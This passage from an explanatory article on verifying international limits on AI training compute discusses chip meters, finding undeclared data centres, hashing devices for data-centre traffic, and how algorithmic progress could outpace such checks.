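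Inspectors might instead ask developers to save copies of a model's weights during training. They could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they got the same results. Ansari thinks this needs more research before a treaty could use it. Meters built into chips are not ready yet either, although some chips already have counters that engineers use to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

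### Looking for undeclared data centres

Swipe samples can reveal past enrichment, but AI chips leave no equivalent trace in a room that once held them. Inspectors would have to look for unusual buildings, heavy electricity use and gaps in sales records, or hear from people who knew about the site.

Existing records leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners but identified the data centres holding only about 15 per cent of the total. It focused on the largest sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for 34 simultaneous runs of 29,000 chips each. Many of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has traced.

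Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. A single site with the 29,000 chips in the example would probably be visible if nobody tried to hide it, but one with the 290 chips needed to break a 10²⁴ limit would not. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a government conceals them.

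A register of new chips would make the search easier, because inspectors would only have to look for chips made before the register began. Those chips would also fall further behind new ones each year, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium can remain useful for decades.

Whistleblowers might be the best source of information about smaller sites, since even a secret project needs staff. Defectors and exiles helped expose secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. Programs to protect and reward informants could begin without any new technology. But nobody can predict whether someone will speak up, and a small, loyal team is less likely to produce an informant.

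### Protecting secrets during inspection

The conflict between transparency and security is especially strong for AI companies, because an inspector with full access could leave with a copy of the model, which isn't possible with a nuclear reactor. Inspectors would need to check the work without seeing the weights or the training methods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would calculate a short code, called a hash, for each piece of data that passed. Changing the data would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody could practically reconstruct the data from the hash alone.

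Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company could monitor what the device sent to make sure nothing else left. Later, the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and ask for the original data, which the company would send to a separate, secure computer. The inspectors would learn whether the data matched the hashes and followed the rules, without reading it. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

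The authors estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far it is only a design. The device would mainly make it harder to take the results of secret work out of a data centre, so inspectors would need other methods to detect the work itself.

Chips can also run a test on confidential data without showing the data to the people who set the test. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but they suspect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Ansari argues that equipment for a treaty does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that someone has tampered with it. IAEA seals work this way.

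### Whether verification can keep up with algorithms

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually be confident in checks on the largest AI projects. They describe six sources of evidence that would support one another, so anyone cheating would have to get past several of them. Sceptics reply that better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous system, until the checks no longer cover it.

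Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year (again, the rate is invented). A system that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 7,250 after two years and 900 after five. By the time secure meters had been developed and spread, the same system would need about 640 chips if that took five and a half years, or 110 if it took eight. Monitoring would still work on declared chips, but a hidden site of that size would be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks.

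Governments could try to slow the improvement of algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors look for new methods in training runs on monitored computers. Software would also scan people's exchanges with AI systems for signs of banned research. This would address the sceptics' objection more directly than counting chips, but it would be far more intrusive. In 1946, Acheson's consultants expected people to resent similar monitoring of scientists. Negotiators would also have to define what counts as a forbidden idea, which is harder than setting a limit on chips.

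Baker and colleagues accept that limits on compute probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to understand the most advanced systems early and prepare defences before other people can build similar ones. This aim is more realistic than permanent prevention, and it answers much of the sceptics' case. An agreement that requires safety tests for the largest projects, or slows them down for a few years, can work even if small projects eventually catch up. A permanent ban on a dangerous ability would need much more than counting chips.

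The more limited kind of agreement could start with declarations, visits, sales records and protection for whistleblowers while researchers improved the sensors. Governments could also set up a register of new chips before agreeing on any limits. If they wait, companies will sell millions more chips without recording where they go, and inspectors will have to search for them.
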